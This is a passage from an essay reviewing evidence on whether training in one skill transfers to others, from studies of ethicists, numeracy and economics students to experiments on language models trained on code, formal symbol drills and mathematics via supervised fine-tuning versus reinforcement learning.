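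In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust report the same general result across their studies. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) see this result as a challenge to the view that explicit reasoning can substantially change people's moral opinions and, through them, their behaviour.

The challenge is weaker for opinions than for behaviour. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to object to eating mammals. Their reading and arguing may well have caused this difference, although people who already worry about animals may also be drawn to ethics. The comparison also doesn't show that studying ethics never improves anyone's conduct. Perhaps people who struggle to behave well take up ethics for that reason, and would behave worse without it. But the surveys do make it hard to believe that professional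 skill in moral argument brings a large general improvement in conduct.

In a later experiment, published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer found that an ethics lesson can change what people do. They worked with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article about the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others had a similar lesson about giving to charity, so both groups got the same kind of attention. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

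| Lesson | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics of eating meat | 52% | 45% |
| Ethics of charity | 52% | 52% |

The study measured behavior involving real money, using students' purchases of at least $4.99. An optional film went with each lesson, so the arguments may not explain the whole effect. The lesson on the ethics of meat changed behavior on that subject, but the study did not test whether it made students kinder in other ways. The study gives a reason to think that moral arguments can change people's behavior, but not that general skill in argument does.

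### Numerate people and political evidence

Many moral decisions depend on facts. For example, someone who wants to protect tenants has to find out whether a rent cap would help them, and mathematical skill should help with that. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested whether people use that skill fairly when the facts are politically charged.

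They first measured people's numeracy, which is their ability and inclination to use quantitative information. Then they gave them the results of an imaginary experiment. In one version, it concerned a cream for skin rashes:

| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Testing whether the cream works requires comparing the proportions of patients who improved. The rash improved for 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream (75%) and for 107 of the 128 who did not (84%), so patients did better without it. The cream can look effective because 223 is the largest number in the table. Most people got the problem wrong, though the more numerate did substantially better than the rest.

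Other people saw the same numbers presented as the results of a study of cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Their answers were less accurate overall and depended on their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues explain this by selective effort. A numerate person who likes the quick answer accepts it, while one who dislikes it looks again and finds the mistake. A less numerate person can't find the mistake either way.

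Later studies make the second half of this result doubtful. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave a similar problem about immigration policy to 746 people in Western Europe. Political outlook again affected how people read the data, but the highly numerate were not more divided than others. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* also reports that people favoured the answers they wanted, but not that numeracy made this worse. When its participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose the correct one, even if it contradicted their beliefs.

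The bias may not come from people's wishes. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, question how the effect arises. Someone who sincerely believes that gun bans reduce crime has some reason to look harder at a table that appears to show otherwise, just as a chemist would recheck a measurement that conflicts with what she knows. This extra scrutiny could produce the same pattern of answers even in someone with no desire to defend their side.

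I would not rely on the claim that mathematical skill makes people more partisan. There is better evidence that the skill alone doesn't make them impartial, and that it helps more when something prompts them to apply it to a conclusion they like. The researchers compared people who already differed in numeracy, and did not teach anyone mathematics.

### Economics students

Economics combines formal training with a subject about how people treat each other. Students learn to work out mathematically what a self-interested person would do, and can apply this to their own dealings. Economists have long had a poor reputation in this respect. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan quote an 1879 essay by Francis Amasa Walker, later the first president of the American Economic Association, on why "real people" disliked economists.

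In their best-known experiment, published in 1993, students played a prisoner's dilemma for money. Two players each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Defecting paid a dollar more whatever the other player did, but both players got more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Economics majors defected about 60% of the time, and other students about 39%.

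The economics students may have understood the game better, but they may also have been less cooperative before they took any economics. Frank and colleagues therefore asked students at the beginning and end of a term whether they would, for example, return a lost envelope of cash. By the end of the term, more students in a microeconomics course that emphasised self-interest than in an astronomy course had become less likely to say they would act honestly. This suggests that the teaching had some effect on what students said they would do, but the questions did not measure what they actually did.

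Dozens of studies followed. *The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching* (Etzioni, 2015) found that most of them report worse behaviour or attitudes among economists and economics students, but this could be a selection effect.

Every student at the University of Zurich had to decide each semester whether to give money to two social funds. Frey and Meier (2003) used these decisions to compare economics students with others over five semesters. According to a summary by Grant, an organisational psychologist, the data covered more than 28,000 students, and 62% of economics students gave, compared with 69% of the others. Before their first lectures, the figures were 71% and 75%, so more than half of the seven-point gap existed from the start. After further analysis, Frey and Meier attributed the difference to selection, not teaching.

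Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing changes over time in University of Massachusetts Amherst students who did and did not take one of four intermediate microeconomics courses. The courses differed in content, but none had a discernible effect on how selfishly students behaved in experiments or how selfish they expected others to be. The only sign of a political effect was that students who took the courses may have become somewhat less opposed to highly restrictive immigration policies. However, a single course is limited exposure, and students at the intermediate level had probably already learned economic theory's assumption that people act in their own interest.

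## Pretraining experiments with code and meaningless symbols

Researchers can train one language model on ordinary text and an otherwise identical one on text mixed with code, then give both the same tests. This comes close to sending the same pupil through school twice, once with geometry and once without. Because the researchers choose the training data, the comparison avoids the selection effects that trouble studies of Latin, where pupils may choose their own courses.

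### Why comparing released models proves little

Many studies of code instead compared models that companies had already released. Petty and colleagues explain why this can mislead even when the models are open to inspection. Meta's Code Llama, for example, is its Llama 2 model with further training on code. If Code Llama does better on a reasoning test, the cause could be the code or the longer training. Comparing the two models also can't show how much code is best, because it tests only one amount of extra code. Studies of this kind have disagreed. One concluded that code makes models better at keeping track of the things a text describes, while another found no benefit on tasks adapted from cognitive psychology.

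An early attempt to do better was that of Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* They trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on a mixture of text and Python code, and compared it with two models that another team had trained on text alone. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
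|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese judicial examination | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining significantly improves general reasoning, and that it helps less when it first appears in later training. The table supports this only weakly. The three logic scores match 8, 10 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so the two smaller models may differ by a single question. The code model was also trained on about 42 billion tokens, compared with about 26.5 billion for the smaller text-only model, as Petty and colleagues point out. The extra training data could explain the small gains on the other tests.

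### Two ways to add code

Petty and colleagues designed their own experiments to remove this problem. Their models had only 374 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which let them train many versions. For each mixture of text and code, they trained five models from different random starting points, or seeds, so that one lucky run could not determine the result. The text came from a large collection of English web pages and the code from public GitHub repositories.

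They described each mixture by the share of code, m:

N_code = m × N_total

N_text = (1 − m) × N_total

In the first design, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code varied from 0% to 90%. At 50%, the model trained on 66 billion tokens each of code and text, and at 90%, on only 13.2 billion tokens of text. This design suits a developer with a fixed budget, but a model that does worse with more code may have trained on too little English text.

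In the second design, the text stayed at 132 billion tokens and the code came on top:

N_total = 132 billion / (1 − m)

At 50% code, the highest proportion Petty and colleagues tried, the total was 132 / 0.5 = 264 billion tokens. Every model now trained on the same amount of English, but models with more code trained for longer. They therefore also trained models on text alone for the same total number of tokens.

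### What code helped and what it harmed

In one set of tests, the models learned to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formal notation that marks who did what to whom. The test sentences combined familiar pieces in new ways. For example, a model that had seen "hedgehog" only as the object of a verb might have to handle it as the subject. More code helped in both designs. On the harder sentences in a simplified version of the task, the fitted line rises by 15 to 17 percentage points between no code and all code, although no model was trained on code alone.

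Petty and colleagues found that training on code made the models better at working out which noun belonged with which verb. It had hardly any effect on whether they balanced the brackets that the notation requires, so learning to close brackets in code explains little of the improvement. Code also improved multiple-choice arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. When the total amount of training data was fixed, arithmetic scores peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall.

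More code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, a task where the answer had to be in English. This happened in both designs, even though the task also requires combining familiar pieces in new ways. So the models improved where the answer looked like code but did not gain a general ability to recombine what they knew, which fits the theory of identical elements.

Pretraining on code was also associated with lower scores on several tasks from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests. One tested general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has. Another involved identifying the meaning shared by words like "pyre" and "pyrotechnics". A third had questions about fantastical situations, such as whether the devil still controls a soul that the postal service lost.

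The fourth task is the closest to social judgment. It tests implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without saying it. For example, if someone asks "But aren't you afraid?" and hears that sharks never attack anybody, the answer is no. People constantly communicate this way, so a model that misses such hints will misunderstand them, even if it is good at arithmetic.

That doesn't show that code harms social understanding in general. Implicature is a single task, and Petty and colleagues found it by searching many tasks for ones where scores fell as code increased. With so many tasks, some would show a downward trend by chance.

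### Testing the whole collection

Petty and colleagues used permutation tests to check whether chance could explain the overall pattern. For each BigBench task, they fitted a line relating the models' scores to the amount of code in their training data. A positive slope meant that more code went with higher scores. They then shuffled the labels showing how much code each model was trained on and fitted the lines again. If code has no effect, the real slopes should look like those from the shuffled data.

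On multiple-choice tasks with the total fixed, the real slopes varied more from task to task than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 tries). The upper quartile of the slopes, which a quarter of the tasks exceed, was also higher (p = 0.006). But neither the average slope nor the lower quartile differed significantly.

The paper's discussion goes further, stating that training on code tends to produce a statistically significant improvement in aggregate BigBench performance and is helpful on balance. The tests support a narrower conclusion, that code clearly helps some tasks and makes its effects more uneven. They don't show that the average task improves, though they could have missed a small average benefit.

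Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues ran a similar study at about the same time, using models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters and keeping the total amount of data fixed. According to Petty and colleagues, Aryabumi's team also found that more code lowered scores on world-knowledge tests, and that performance on natural-language tasks fell once code exceeded 25% of the data.

Petty and colleagues saw the losses even when the amount of English stayed the same, so the losses can't be explained only by code replacing text about the world. The researchers suggest that the share of English matters, because a model that reads proportionally less of it picks up weaker habits suited to language. Alternatively, a small model may have too few parameters to learn both code and English well, in which case the losses might shrink in larger models. If the share is what matters, code could weaken the norms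 that Harry Law thinks models absorb from ordinary writing, even when developers remove no text to make room for it.

### Which properties of code matter

Later researchers studied which features of code help. They mostly fine-tuned existing models, which takes much less compute than pretraining, so their results may not hold for models trained on code from the start.

The largest such study, *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025), includes 3,331 experiments on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It first compared four options for each of 14 models: no further training, training on code, training on ordinary instructions, and training on an equal mixture of code and instructions. One of the two options with code did best on 64% of the natural-language tasks. This is only modestly impressive, because chance alone would produce 50%. The equivalent figure for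 mathematics and code comprehension, 86%, is more convincing.

They then damaged the code in different ways and trained models on the damaged versions. To remove clues to the code's meaning, they renamed every variable to something like "var_4", replaced keywords with nonsense such as "garply", moved comments to the wrong places, or added absurd ones warning that the code might summon aliens. They altered its structure by stripping out all the spaces or rewriting the program as pseudocode, a flowchart, numbered steps in English or code in an invented language.

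Changes to structure did more harm than changes to meaning, especially on mathematics and code. Among the structural changes, pseudocode and flowcharts often did as well as real code on tasks other than writing code, while numbered steps in plain English generally did worst. Code with misleading comments remained competitive with intact code. Waheed and colleagues infer that the models benefit from regular patterns that remain even when the code is nonsense.

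This makes it less likely that code teaches models much about people. A program that calculates late fees for tenants refers to people mainly through its names and comments, such as a variable called "tenant_income" or a note explaining why the fee doesn't apply to someone in hospital. Losing those parts did relatively little harm to the models' performance. But the researchers tested general knowledge, science, logic and following instructions, so we can't say how losing them would affect moral judgment.

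Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Code Is Equal*, asked whether complicated programs are better training material than simple ones. They measured complexity by lines of working code and by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. A program with no yes-or-no decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and each decision adds one. They sorted programs into five sets from simplest to most complex, added a sixth that mixed all levels, and fine-tuned six models on each set. Every set contained 8,087 examples.

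Twist and colleagues repeated this with two collections of programs and two measures of complexity, which made 24 comparisons. In 20 of them, or 83%, at least one of the five sorted sets did better than the mixed set. The same rate would be expected by chance if all six sets were equally good, because the mixed set would come first one time in six and at least one of the others would beat it the other five times. Twist and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that developers should choose code of a particular complexity.

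Some of their other results are harder to dismiss. Qwen models did best with programs with a complexity of about 10 in both collections, though these were among the simplest programs in one collection and the most complex in the other. Mistral's model did best with very simple or very complex programs, while Llama models got worse on several tests as complexity increased. Since the best kind of code varies from one model to another, it seems unlikely that code trains a single reasoning ability.

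### Drill before the first word

Pre-pretraining on meaningless symbols is a purer test of formal discipline than training on code, because even damaged code reflects human purposes. It is the closest machine equivalent of drilling pupils in Latin, although the model, unlike a pupil, has not learned anything yet.

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A simple program generates a large number of sequences that follow a rule, for example that every bracket that opens must later close. The model trains by predicting the symbols.
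2. The researchers discard the vocabulary layers. One of these turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, and the other turns the model's final numbers into a prediction of the next symbol. They are useless for English, because no bracket corresponds to the word "tenant".
3. The researchers keep the layers in between, attach new vocabulary layers with random values, and train the whole model on ordinary text.

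Jiang and colleagues followed this procedure, while *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) describes transferring the parameters directly. Either way, the model starts training on English without having learned any English words or facts. If it learns faster than a model that skipped the earlier training, the advantage must come from something more abstract.

Both teams found an advantage. Hu and colleagues used sequences with many kinds of bracket, in which pairs could cross each other, as in ([{])}. They trained a model with a billion parameters on 1.63 billion tokens of text alone. A model also trained on brackets predicted text equally well after 1.10 billion tokens in total, including about 30 million tokens of brackets. That is about 33% fewer tokens (1 − 1.10/1.63), and each token of brackets replaced roughly 17 tokens of English.

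Jiang and colleagues trained models on simple list operations, such as sorting, removing duplicates and merging two lists. After training on 2.1 million tokens of these operations, models with about 124 million parameters matched models without this training while using only 55% as much English text, 67% as much code or 86% as many mathematics problems. The savings were smaller at 1.3 billion parameters, where the models needed 66% as much English text or 75% as much code.

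### Is it the structure?

Hu and colleagues tested whether any warm-up would help, perhaps by adjusting the parameters to a more convenient size. They trained some models first on random strings, and these models later predicted English worse than models with no warm-up. They also generated imitation bracket sequences that copied how often each symbol followed the previous one or two but did not obey the rule about closing brackets. These helped less than real bracket sequences, and the cruder the imitation, the less it helped.

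When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each sequence, performance fell to about the level of models with no drill. They ran this control only on very small models that then learned tasks such as addition and sorting, so it doesn't directly show how shuffling would affect learning English. Hu and colleagues' experiment with imitation brackets largely provides that evidence. Jiang and colleagues also shuffled the drilled models' parameters within each layer. This kept the parameters' sizes the same but removed most of the benefit, so size can't explain it.

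The structure in the drill therefore seems to matter. These experiments support some form of transfer from abstract training better than most studies of school subjects do, because the researchers held everything else constant and tested the obvious alternatives.

### Why the type of drill matters

Jiang and colleagues' small models show no sign that drill strengthens a general ability. If it did, most of the demanding drills should have helped with most tasks, and they did not. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in per cent, on three tasks that they learned after different drills. In the retrieval task, the model has to find the value paired with a given marker in a long list.

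| Drill | Retrieval | Addition with reversed digits | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets of four kinds | 98.3 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Patterns of cells that change by a fixed rule | 10.5 | 91.1 | 76.9 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Merging two lists | 9.8 | 50.8 | 16.9 |
| Copying | 18.8 | 42.7 | 19.9 |

Pretraining on brackets made retrieval nearly perfect but addition much worse. Pretraining on merging lists ruined sorting. The ten runs behind some averages differ widely, but the biggest gains and losses are far too large to be noise. The girls who memorised poetry for W. G. Sleight showed a similar mixture of gains and losses.

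The table also suggests that it is hard to predict which drills will help. The list-merging drill did badly on all three of these tasks, but it was one of the best for learning English and code.

Hu and colleagues think drills help with language when the sequences have a nested structure, as sentences do, and follow a rule that this type of neural network can learn reliably. Consider the sentence "The letters that the agent sent to the tenant were misleading." A reader has to remember "letters" until the verb to know that it should be "were" and not "was", which resembles remembering an open bracket until it closes. Copying a sequence involves no nesting, and as their theory predicts, practice at copying made models worse at predicting English, although it improved their scores on grammar. Beyond a certain point, more training on brackets also made the models worse at learning English.

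On this theory, the brackets help because they share a specific feature with sentences. Similarly, the pupils in Haag and Stern's study who had taken four years of Latin improved at German grammar but not at reasoning.

### Logic before language

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained a model on logical proofs, which a program built by chaining together 247 patterns of valid inference. In each exercise, the model received some premises, the steps already derived and the conclusion to reach, and had to produce the next step. For example, "Q or P" follows from "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". The letters had no meaning, and the program kept changing them so that the model could not rely on particular letters.

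After about 2.6 billion tokens of this, Cheng and colleagues discarded the vocabulary layers and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. That is far more text than Hu or Jiang had used. They trained three other models of the same size, about 254 million parameters, in the same way but with a different first stage or none. These were the average final scores on 17 elementary tasks, such as forming plurals, copying strings and answering simple questions about a sentence:

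| First stage | Final score |
|---|---|
| Logical proofs | 87.4% |
| Formal languages (brackets) | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Simple algorithms (list operations) | 76.8% |

The logic model's large lead is hard to interpret for several reasons. Cheng and colleagues ran each condition only once over the full 100 billion tokens. They chose the 17 tasks from a set of 130 because at least one drilled model had reached 80% on them, which could favour drilled models over the undrilled one. Some tasks had only 20 questions. The researchers report that the logic model reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than the undrilled model needed. But the undrilled model finished at 77.3%, so unless 36 billion is only a lower limit, its score must have reached 80% and then fallen. In that case, scores can shift by about three points during training, and the differences among the lower three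 models may mean little.

The comparison may also be unfair to the simpler drills. Jiang and colleagues found that a few million tokens of list operations were enough and that more did not always help, but here the model trained on about 2.75 billion. The logic exercises could run to 2,048 tokens, the length of the passages in the later text training, while the other drills stopped at 128. Practice with long sequences might explain part of the advantage that Cheng and colleagues attribute to logic.

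The four models performed similarly on more general measures. The two best drills lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by only about 1% compared with no drill. All four models reached about 80% on a standard grammar test early in training and stayed there. Logic seems to have helped with particular skills much more than with language as a whole.

### What carries over inside the model

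Hu and colleagues trained a language model on brackets, then identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting them. Attention heads are components that let a model draw on information from earlier in a sequence. The researchers then trained the full model on English and switched off the other half of the heads. With only the "bracket" heads active, the model predicted English and judged grammar better than it did with randomly chosen halves or with the half that had mattered less for brackets. This suggests that the model was reusing the heads it had relied on for brackets to process English.

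Jiang and colleagues transferred only some of the pretrained layers and gave the rest new random values. In one case, a model pretrained on copying scored 19% on the retrieval task when it kept all its layers, but 99% when it kept only the attention layers. Pretraining had taught the attention layers something useful but left something harmful in the rest of the network.

For ordinary English, however, keeping the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, worked better than keeping the attention layers. Jiang and colleagues find this puzzling, because researchers generally think that feed-forward layers store facts, and the drills contain none. The result is also somewhat at odds with Hu and colleagues' emphasis on attention heads, although the two teams used different drills and methods.

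Cheng and colleagues found that the logic drill concentrated the model's internal activity along fewer directions, and this lasted through 100 billion tokens of text. The drilled model was also easier to compress. With about a third of its connections removed, it still matched the complete undrilled model on the 17 tasks.

Models therefore carry over something abstract from training on symbols to working with words. The best-supported candidates are ways of linking distant parts of a sequence. These might help a model follow a long tenancy agreement, but they include no view about what an agent owes a tenant.

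### From predicting text to judging people

None of these studies set out to test moral judgment or conduct, and none reported a separate result for either. They offer only indirect evidence about social judgment. In Petty and colleagues' experiments, more code went with worse scores on implicature. Cheng and colleagues' tasks included questions such as who "she" is in "Alice told Bob that she would be late." A model can answer that by matching the pronoun to a name, without using social judgment.

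Drill might still help indirectly. A model that learns more from each page should learn more from novels, advice columns and arguments about fairness, which are presumably where it gets most of its moral ideas. But it would also learn more from everything else in the data, including letters by agents who know how to stall a tenant past a deadline. Better text prediction on average doesn't show which texts the model now predicts better.

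Testing this properly would take much larger models. Jiang and colleagues' drill raised accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test of common sense from 27.6% to 28.3%, where guessing would give 25%. A model that close to guessing can't usefully answer questions about a difficult moral case. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether the benefits of their logic drill remain after supervised fine-tuning.

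## How far mathematical post-training improves other tasks

Post-training experiments mostly use larger models than the pretraining experiments, so researchers can check whether more training on mathematics improves planning, science or conversation. The effect seems to depend on whether the model is trained to copy example solutions (SFT) or is rewarded for its own correct answers (RL).

### The same questions, two ways of training

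In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained but not post-trained. They collected about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model wrote solutions, and they kept those with correct final answers for training. For RL, Qwen3-14B-Base made 16 attempts at each problem and never saw a worked solution.

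Both methods worked well for mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, the score rose from 13.0% to 55.7% with RL and to 52.0% with SFT on solutions from the larger model's thinking mode. These are the scores on eight tests outside mathematics:

| Test | Before | After SFT with thinking | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
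| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

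RL improved all eight scores, though some only slightly. SFT improved two and lowered six. Huan and colleagues call the first four tests "other reasoning" and the last four "non-reasoning". None of them measures moral judgment or the ability to infer what another person believes or wants.

Some of these scores probably don't measure what the tests were designed to measure. Guessing should get about half of the HaluEval questions right, so a score of 2.3% probably means that the model's answers were not in the form the scoring program required. That is still a fault, because someone who asks a simple question wants a simple answer, but it is different from losing the ability to tell fact from invention. The same problem may explain why the untrained model scored only 10.0% on questions about a passage it had just read.

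### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number. For each test, they first calculate the relative gain:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

They average the relative gains within each group of tests and define the Transferability Index as:

index = 100 × average relative gain outside mathematics / average relative gain in mathematics

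The index is positive if the other scores rose on average and negative if they fell. For RL, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests were 3.285, 3.086, 0.454 and 0.211, averaging 1.759. The gains on the four non-reasoning tests were 1.820, 0.093, 0.012 and 0.140, averaging 0.516. The index is therefore 100 × 0.516 / 1.759, or +29.3. For SFT with thinking, it is 100 × (−0.648) / 1.570, or −41.2.

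The RL index of +29.3 depends mostly on one test, CoQA. The CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 1.820, which accounts for almost 90% of the total for RL. A rise of 18 points from a starting score of 70 would have been a relative gain of only 0.26. Without CoQA, the index falls to about +5 for RL and stays strongly negative for SFT, at about −37. The damage from SFT is therefore well supported, but RL helped only slightly on these tasks.

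The planning test, ACPBench, has the same effect on the "other reasoning" group. The paper reports an average score of 60.0 for RL, but the four listed scores average 51.0, and the reported indices don't match them either. Recalculated from the listed scores, the index is about +84 for RL and +86 for SFT with thinking, almost all of it from ACPBench. Without that test, the figures are +15 and about zero.

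Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also give a worse score to a model that lost less on other tasks. Huan and colleagues trained another SFT model on solutions written without the thinking mode. Its average relative change on the non-reasoning tests was −0.451, compared with −0.648 for the thinking version. But because it had improved little in mathematics, its index was −250, about six times worse than the thinking version's.

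### Models that others had trained

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 reasoning models that other teams had released. All nine SFT models in their main comparison had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six RL models had a positive index, and the sixth scored −6.8.

The models' different starting points weaken this evidence for RL. Seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions well, while all six RL models started from versions that had only been pretrained. A model that already follows instructions has more ability to lose and less to gain than one that doesn't. The fairest comparison in the audit is between two models that started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on the same large collection of questions, some of them outside mathematics. The index was +38.9 for the RL model and −56.6 for the SFT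 model, which agrees with the controlled experiment.

### Why RL disturbs a model less

The usual explanation is that RL works with answers the model already tends to give. Suppose a model solves a problem in 4 of its 16 attempts, and each correct attempt earns a reward of 1. The training procedure that Huan and colleagues used compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

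The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate a teacher's solutions. For each token in a solution, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.7 for a token given a probability of 50%, but 4.6 for one given 1%. SFT therefore pushes the model hardest towards the tokens it was least likely to write, including those that only reflect the teacher's style.

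Huan and colleagues found the difference this predicts. For each token the trained models wrote, they checked how highly the original model would have ranked it. The ranking differed by an average of 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for the SFT model without thinking. When asked for a resignation email, the RL model wrote an answer containing 14 tokens whose rank had changed. An SFT model's answer contained 158, including many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in an email like this. Some RL procedures penalize moving away from the original model, but Huan and colleagues had switched that penalty off, so it can't explain the difference.

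Their measure of changes inside the model fits this account less well. On the non-reasoning tasks, it was nearly the same for RL (36.9) and SFT with thinking (38.2), although one model improved on those tasks and the other got much worse.

RL can still make a model forget. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In this analysis, RL strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems and keeps the model's original preferences among them, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in the examples. RL can therefore suppress a strategy that did not help with the training problems, even if another task needs it. In the paper's tests, Qwen3-14B used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before RL on mathematics and 2.66 after.

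### Whether SFT is really worse

Later experiments make the contrast between the methods less sharp. Zhou and colleagues had already found that the length of the solutions matters. A model trained on short mathematical solutions got worse on six of eight general reasoning tests. But LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on only 817 long solutions, improved on all six non-mathematical tests they gave it. Its score rose from 26.4% to 44.5% on logic-grid puzzles and from 65.4% to 73.1% on a test of logical reading, where its average answer grew from about 410 tokens to 2,300.

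Zhou and colleagues tested whether the length of the solutions was responsible by having GPT-4o shorten the solutions used to train a similar model. The model trained on the short versions did worse than the original model on most of the tests. Training seems to transfer largely a habit of working at length and checking the result. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that this habit can also spread from puzzles to mathematics. After SFT on puzzles alone, a model checked its work about four times per answer on hard mathematics problems, up from 0.1 times before.

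Huan and colleagues also audited LIMO, and found an index of +16.8 for other reasoning tasks and −6.7 for non-reasoning tasks. Zhou and colleagues mostly tested tasks on which longer thinking helps, so the two teams don't disagree much about this model.

SFT may also look worse because it usually gets less training data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RL used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution. SFT improved general reasoning less than RL did when trained on about 15,000 solutions, but about as much when trained on about 138,000, the number of attempts RL had used. Roughly 98,000 of these had wrong final answers, but adding them helped, perhaps because they still contained useful steps.

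SFT did best, and better than RL, when 90% of the solutions came from a version of the same model that had already been through RL. This shows that a model can learn a great deal by copying solutions, but it doesn't make RL unnecessary, because the RL-trained version produced most of them.

After brief SFT, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues, but longer training gave a different result. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes from such results that SFT may transfer poorly because of unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit. However, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that RL on artificial logic proofs improved other tasks, while SFT on 100,000 correct proofs taught the model to write proofs but did not transfer. RL with rewards that ignored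 correctness did not transfer either, so in that experiment practising proofs without accurate feedback was not enough.

The benefit of RL varies between models. Cheng and colleagues repeated the training with nearly the same problems on Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. This may be partly because their Gemma model had already been through instruction training and their Qwen model had not.

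### Learning to answer, or learning to reason

A model with only pretraining may have learned an answer but fail to give it in a usable form. RL on any subject can fix that, because it rewards only clear answers. Scores then rise in other subjects too, even if the model's reasoning hasn't improved.

The results of Hou and colleagues fit this explanation. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 general tests from 33.8 to 43.8, which is a gain of 120 points when summed over the tests. About 95 of those points came from three tests on which the model had started with very low scores. One of these was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of professional knowledge, where its score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. It is very unlikely that mathematics problems taught it that much law and medicine. After one kind of SFT, the model scored 0.7% on the same test, far below what guessing would give.

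*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided this problem by using models that could already follow instructions before RL. It compared 18 released RL models with the versions they started from. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on code. Across questions about law, medicine and finance, and tasks that involved checking facts against tables, their average change was −0.3 points.

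Hu and colleagues then trained models themselves, each on 40,000 problems from one field. After RL on mathematics, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 across everything else. It improved at code but got notably worse at questions about law, medicine and finance. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues describe transfer as consistently weak, though the Llama model's small gain was statistically significant. These models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

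Training on mathematics was supposed to make the letting agency's model better at reading contracts. This evidence casts doubt on even that first step for a model that already answers questions properly. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, RL also raised the score on healthcare exams by only 2.6 points. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise finds that RL on mathematics preserves a model's other skills better than SFT does but improves them only a little.

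### Logic and puzzles

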